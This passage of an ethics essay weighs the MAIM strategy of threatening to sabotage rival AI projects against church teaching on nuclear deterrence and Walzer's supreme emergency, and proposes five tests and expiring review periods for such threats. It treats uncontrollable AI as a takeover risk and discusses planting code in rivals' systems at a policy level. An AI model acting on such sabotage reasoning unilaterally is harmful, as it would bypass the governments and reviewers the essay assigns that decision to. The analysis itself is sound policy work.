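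The bishops knew that this assurance offered civilians little protection. Their advisers told them that the American war plan listed 60 military targets in Moscow alone. Officials admitted that they were prepared to retaliate massively, and that attacks on military targets could kill nearly as many people as attacks on cities. The bishops judged that strikes in such populated areas could be disproportionate even if civilians were not the target. They therefore accepted a deterrent even though the actual plans for using it probably failed their own test.

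Reichberg makes a broader charge of inconsistency in his long essay in *Nuclear Deterrence* (Nebel and Reichberg, 2015), a collection of Church texts. He argues that anyone who makes a threat must be willing to accept what follows if the threat fails, so a person who condemns the use of nuclear weapons cannot approve of threatening it. He also points to the French bishops, who said in 1983 that they were choosing the lesser evil "without pretending that one is choosing a moral good". They then listed the conditions under which deterrence would be "morally acceptable".

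A defender of the American bishops can answer that they never approved of deterrence. They described their position as "a lack of unequivocal condemnation", and one can object to deterrence without demanding that it end immediately, just as a doctor can think a drug harmful without telling the patient to stop taking it at once. Reichberg himself reports that the Church has always wanted countries to give up nuclear weapons together, because a country that disarmed alone would invite blackmail.

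Whether this answer succeeds depends on why the threat is wrong. If it is wrong because of its risk, as McMahan thinks, a time limit helps a great deal. If deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once is about 3 percent over three years (1 − 0.99³) and 33 percent over forty (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). But if the threat is wrong because it involves intending to kill innocent people, a time limit does not help, since it is wrong to intend murder even briefly. People who accept the wrongful intentions principle can therefore tolerate a threat for a limited time only if the threatened act might be permissible.

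Interim acceptance therefore cannot excuse a threat to black out a Chinese or American city so that its residents turn against an AI project. It might excuse a threat to corrupt the project's files when the doubts concern the evidence, the lack of an agreed limit or the danger of escalation, because a government can reduce those doubts with time.

### How the churches changed their minds

The United Methodist bishops in the United States refused to accept nuclear deterrence even as a temporary measure. In *In Defense of Creation* (1986), they concluded that the continuing arms buildup had undermined the case for doing so. They allowed the nuclear powers to keep some weapons for a strictly limited time while reducing them together in agreed stages, and did not ask the United States to disarm alone. But they said that the justification for keeping the weapons had to be reciprocity instead of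 deterrence. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since weapons awaiting dismantling still deter the enemy. But it ties possession to a schedule, which the Catholic bishops had not done.

The Catholic bishops' conditions also needed more detail. In 1993 they explained that "progressive disarmament" had to mean a commitment to eliminating nuclear weapons as a concrete policy goal. In Pax Christi USA's *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1998), 75 American bishops who belonged to the Catholic peace organization concluded that the United States had no such goal and was meeting none of the conditions.

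The bishops wrote that deterrence had turned from an interim policy into an institution. The Department of Energy was planning to spend about $60 billion over a dozen years on maintaining nuclear weapons and testing them without full-scale explosions, and its timetable relied on them until 2065. With the Cold War over, the bishops wrote, its weapons were "in search of new justifications", which now included deterring chemical and biological attacks and protecting vital American interests abroad.

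The Holy See, the Church's central government, was moving the same way. Its representative told the United Nations in 1997 that deterrence "prevents genuine nuclear disarmament" (University of Notre Dame, 2014). In a paper for a conference in Vienna in December 2014 (reprinted in Nebel and Reichberg), the Holy See said that the condition for accepting deterrence "has not been fulfilled — far from it".

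The Vienna paper also questioned the distinction between possessing nuclear weapons and using them. Officers choose targets, run drills, check that the missiles are ready and screen out crew members who might refuse to launch, all before a president decides whether to fire. The point applies even more strongly to sabotage, since an agency often has to break into a rival's network months before it decides whether to damage anything.

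Pope Francis firmly condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and "their very possession" (Pope Francis, 2017, *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*). He repeated at Hiroshima that possessing them is immoral (Pope Francis, 2019, *Address of the Holy Father*). His successor, Leo XIV, wrote in the introduction to a book of his speeches on peace that "it is not atomic weapons that generate peace, but disarmament" (quoted in Hoffman, 2026, *Pope Leo, His Church Splintered by Schism, Doubles Down on Anti-War Crusade*). He appealed again for an end to the arms race on November 25 (ICN, *Pope appeals for an end to wars and the arms race*).

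Leo has also addressed AI in an encyclical. The subtitle of the Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026) gives the encyclical's themes as "Disarming AI and Building a Just Peace". Someone who wants AI disarmed may still object to using threats to achieve that, and Leo's remarks about nuclear weapons suggest that he would.

Reichberg says the Church reached a different verdict by applying the same principles to changed circumstances. This explanation is convincing for 1998 and 2014, when the bishops and the Holy See both cited conditions that governments had failed to meet. It fits Francis less well, because he based his condemnation partly on the risk of an accidental explosion and on the "mentality of fear" that the weapons serve, both of which were present in 1982.

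The timing is also odd, because the Holy See accepted deterrence while nuclear arsenals were growing and gave up on it after they had shrunk by three quarters, from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 16,000 in 2014. *From Deterrence to Abolition; Vatican Revises Stance on Weapons*, an article in the Jesuit magazine America, mentions that officials in Vienna pointed to these cuts. The bishops could reply that they wanted elimination, and that a country modernizing a smaller arsenal is not moving toward it. But in 1983 they had not said how much progress they expected or by when, so officials could cite the cuts as proof that they were complying, even as critics cited the new spending against them.

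The end of the bishops' acceptance also didn't require anyone to act. The American government had never needed their permission to keep its missiles, and it did not retire them when 75 bishops objected. A state that wants its own acceptance of a threat to be temporary has to give someone the power to end it.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

Walzer reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear deterrence without relying on religion. He borrows the term "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill to describe a danger to a political community that is both very close and of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as conquest by the Nazis. Walzer thinks, with some hesitation, that the community's leaders may then violate the rights of innocent people if nothing else will save it.

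Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. In 1940 and 1941 Britain had no major ally fighting beside it, and its bombers were its only means of hitting Germany hard. They were too inaccurate to hit anything much smaller than a city. Walzer thinks the decision to bomb cities may have been defensible at that time. But Britain dropped most of its bombs after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war, when it no longer faced likely defeat. The attack on Dresden killed about 25,000 people in February 1945, less than three months before Germany surrendered. Britain's leaders kept using the huge bomber force they had built for the emergency after the emergency was over.

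Walzer argues that nuclear weapons have made supreme emergency permanent. Each superpower could destroy the other at any moment, and threatening retaliation seemed to be the only practical way to prevent that. He still concludes, in a passage that Nebel and Reichberg quote, that "because deterrence is a bad way, we must seek out others".

Some of Walzer's critics reject the whole exception. In *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency*, Tony Coady (2004) objects that Walzer has no good reason to reserve it for political communities, mostly states. If a state may kill innocent people to save itself, an oppressed group without a state could claim the same right, and so perhaps could a company or a family. Coady thinks it is safer not to grant the exception to anyone. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would also reject it, because they think it is always wrong to kill the innocent on purpose.

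A permanent emergency is also a strange idea. People let ambulances run red lights because they do so rarely and for a few minutes. If every car could always do this, red lights would no longer regulate traffic. Walzer can correctly answer that a danger does not become smaller by lasting longer, but then the exception has no natural end, and only the duty to look for alternatives limits it.

An AI that nobody could stop might be horrifying enough to count as a supreme emergency. Judging when the danger is close is harder, because expert forecasts differ by years and the last steps of development could be fast. If a government had excellent evidence that a rival was days from releasing such an AI, Walzer's argument might excuse even a strike that killed a few night guards. It gives much less support to a threat meant to last for years. The bishops' conditions are more useful for that kind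 of threat, since they govern what a state does while maintaining it.

### Five tests for a threat of sabotage

The bishops' conditions failed to end nuclear deterrence, but with some changes they can serve as tests for a threat against AI projects. The bishops did not say how to tell when a condition had failed, so the table adds a sign of failure for each one.

| Test for the threatening state | Nuclear condition it comes from | Sign that the acceptance has lapsed |
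|---|---|---|
| It threatens only dangerous projects | Deterrence only to prevent nuclear use | Officials use the threat in a trade dispute or against a commercial lead |
| It has no more capacity for sabotage than stopping those projects requires | Sufficiency | Its agencies plant code in the power grid or in data centers that do ordinary work |
| It does not use the delay to get ahead | No search for superiority | Its own developers cross the red line it drew for the rival |
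| It follows a verifiable path to an agreement | A step toward disarmament | It refuses inspections that it demands of the rival |
| It sets a review date | An interim policy, not a long-term basis for peace | The date passes and nobody with the power to end the threat has reviewed it |

MAIM comes close to passing the test of purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues direct the threat at "destabilizing" projects and want to spare data centers that only serve customers. But they also predict that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A country can fall far behind just because its rival has better engineers, and a threat against that would protect the country's rank rather than anyone's safety. To pass the test, a government would name the forbidden conduct, such as fully automated AI research, and promise to leave a rival alone if it was only ahead.

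The test of capacity is harder for MAIM to pass. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest no upper limit on the arsenal of cyberattacks they want states to build. If a rival does its most dangerous work at four sites, access to those four may be enough, while access to forty others would mostly add the power to damage its economy. A rival cannot count hidden code the way it can count missile silos, so it will probably assume the worst.

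Hidden code also resembles some of the missiles the bishops opposed. Those missiles were vulnerable and mainly useful for striking first, which is why the bishops objected to them. The victim can delete hidden code once it is found, so a government that fears discovery has a reason to attack early. The government should prefer methods that would still work if it waited, even if they are slower or less destructive.

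A deeper difference between MAIM and what the bishops accepted is that sabotage under MAIM is always the first attack. The bishops saw no situation in which starting a nuclear war could be right, however limited the first strike, because nobody could be sure of controlling what followed. Attacking first may be tolerable if the attack is a careful cyberattack, which is much less likely to start a nuclear war. But by the bishops' reasoning, a threat of missile strikes on a nuclear-armed country would be very hard to accept even for a limited time.

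A state could use the delay to get ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues make competitiveness one of the three parts of their strategy, alongside deterrence and keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. They want states to build chip factories, recruit foreign scientists and adopt AI in their armed forces. A state can do all this without automating its AI research, so these measures need not conflict with the test. A conflict arises if the state continues the work it has stopped elsewhere. Suppose a rival is six months ahead and sabotage sets it back by a year. If the saboteur keeps going, it will end up six months ahead, and the rival will have the same fear that led to the sabotage.

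Under MAIM, the rival's ability to retaliate with sabotage is supposed to stop the threatening state from taking the lead itself. That works only while both sides are about equally good at sabotage. A state with better defenses could take the lead and keep it, so the test requires the threatening state to keep its own projects within the same red line and let the rival check.

MAIM offers a better path to an agreement than nuclear deterrence did for much of its history. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and "joint off-switches", which would let governments disable a dangerous project together instead of attacking it separately. AI and Faith's *Does Superintelligence Scare You?*, a religious response to MAIM, suggests complementing the threat with international cooperation for the common good, though it does not address whether the threat is permissible.

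Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also count it as an advantage that the standoff can stabilize relations "without lengthy treaty negotiations". If officials come to believe this, they will have less reason to negotiate, an objection the Holy See came to make to nuclear deterrence. The bishops asked whether each step made disarmament more likely, and the same question is useful here. A mutual promise not to fortify data centers, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, might make the standoff calmer, but it would keep both sides open to attack and do nothing to end the threat. Listing each country's largest data centers and then holding trial inspections would bring an agreement nearer.

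The American and Chinese talks have not limited what anyone may build, so a government making the threat today could not honestly say that it was on a path to an agreement with such limits. It could propose a path, with a date for each step.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", but they don't set a date for reviewing it. John Paul II did not want nuclear deterrence to be permanent either, and the superpowers still rely on it 44 years after his message. Governments that adopted MAIM would have to set a review date and decide who would conduct the review.

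### When the conditions fail

The rival may be the one that blocks an agreement. If the United States offered to stop automated AI research under mutual inspection and China refused, it would be unfair to judge the American threat unacceptable for lack of progress. Under that rule, China could remove the threat's justification simply by staying away from the talks. The test should therefore be what the threatening state offers and does. The state passes if it keeps a serious offer open, including inspections of its own projects.

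The government cannot rely on that offer forever, though. After several years of refusals, it can no longer treat the threat as temporary and has to defend it as a lasting policy. That defense may still succeed if the sabotage itself would be permissible, but the government can no longer excuse a doubtful arrangement by saying that it will soon be over.

Some failures should immediately end acceptance of the threat. If a state crosses its own red line while threatening its rival, the threat no longer gives both of them more time. Using the threat to win a trade concession is nearly as bad, because the rival learns that halting dangerous research will not keep it safe. Other failures should be repaired. If inspectors arrive two months late because the two governments cannot agree on visas, that is not enough to conclude that the whole policy is a fraud.

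The threat can also end because the danger has passed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar standard for AI. If researchers could show that a project met it, the risk of losing control of the AI would no longer justify sabotage, with or without a treaty. Nobody can yet calculate the risk from an AI project with anything like that precision, so a state should not make its threat depend on whether a rival has done so.

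A review date needs consequences, such as the policy lapsing unless it is renewed. A week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States Congress authorized the president to use force against those responsible, and it set no end date. Two decades later, presidents were still citing that law to justify force against groups that had not existed in 2001. Congress did put an expiry date in the 2008 law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants. It has renewed that law several times, but each renewal forced a public argument, and some brought changes.

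Permission to prepare sabotage should expire in the same way unless a legislature or a cleared review panel renews it. The rival would not know whether the reviewers would renew the permission, and its own refusal to negotiate would give them a reason to do so. This answers the objection officials will raise, that the rival could wait for the expiry date. If the reviewers declined to renew the permission, the government would need to take two steps to end the threat in practice. It should say publicly that it had withdrawn the threat, and its agencies should remove any code they had left in the rival's systems.

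### Whether fast progress helps

In some ways, the speed of AI development makes a time limit easier to keep. The most dangerous period may last a few years, whereas nuclear deterrence has lasted decades, so the threat has less time to become an institution. The means of sabotage can also stop working much sooner than a missile, which can sit in its silo for fifty years. A developer can fix a software flaw overnight, and the agency that planned to exploit it then has to ask for money and permission to find another, which gives officials a chance to reconsider the threat.

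Faster progress in AI, however, does not make diplomacy faster. American and Soviet negotiators took six years to reach the 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range missiles, and the missiles changed little in that time. Negotiators of an AI agreement could spend a year settling on a limit and find that developers had made it obsolete. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a dangerous project by two thirds each year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years (100,000 ÷ 3⁴), and many more companies and countries could afford it.

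Officials will therefore be able to say at every review that the danger has grown since the last one, and they may well be right. So fast progress probably makes a time limit harder to keep overall, even though it gives officials more occasions to reconsider the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect AI inspectors to be useful "in the far future", when dangerous work may need fewer computers. Inspections could reasonably continue that long, but a threat of sabotage that had to cover hundreds of small projects would be a permanent system of policing.

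The reviewers should therefore ask what the government has done during the term, as well as whether the danger has grown. A term of six months would be short enough for these reviews to matter. At the first, the government might have to show that it had offered the rival inspections on equal terms and kept its own developers from crossing the red line. At the second, it might have to show that inspectors from each country had visited at least one site in the other, or that the rival had refused a fair offer. If the government has done none of this, a more frightening forecast does not justify another six months.
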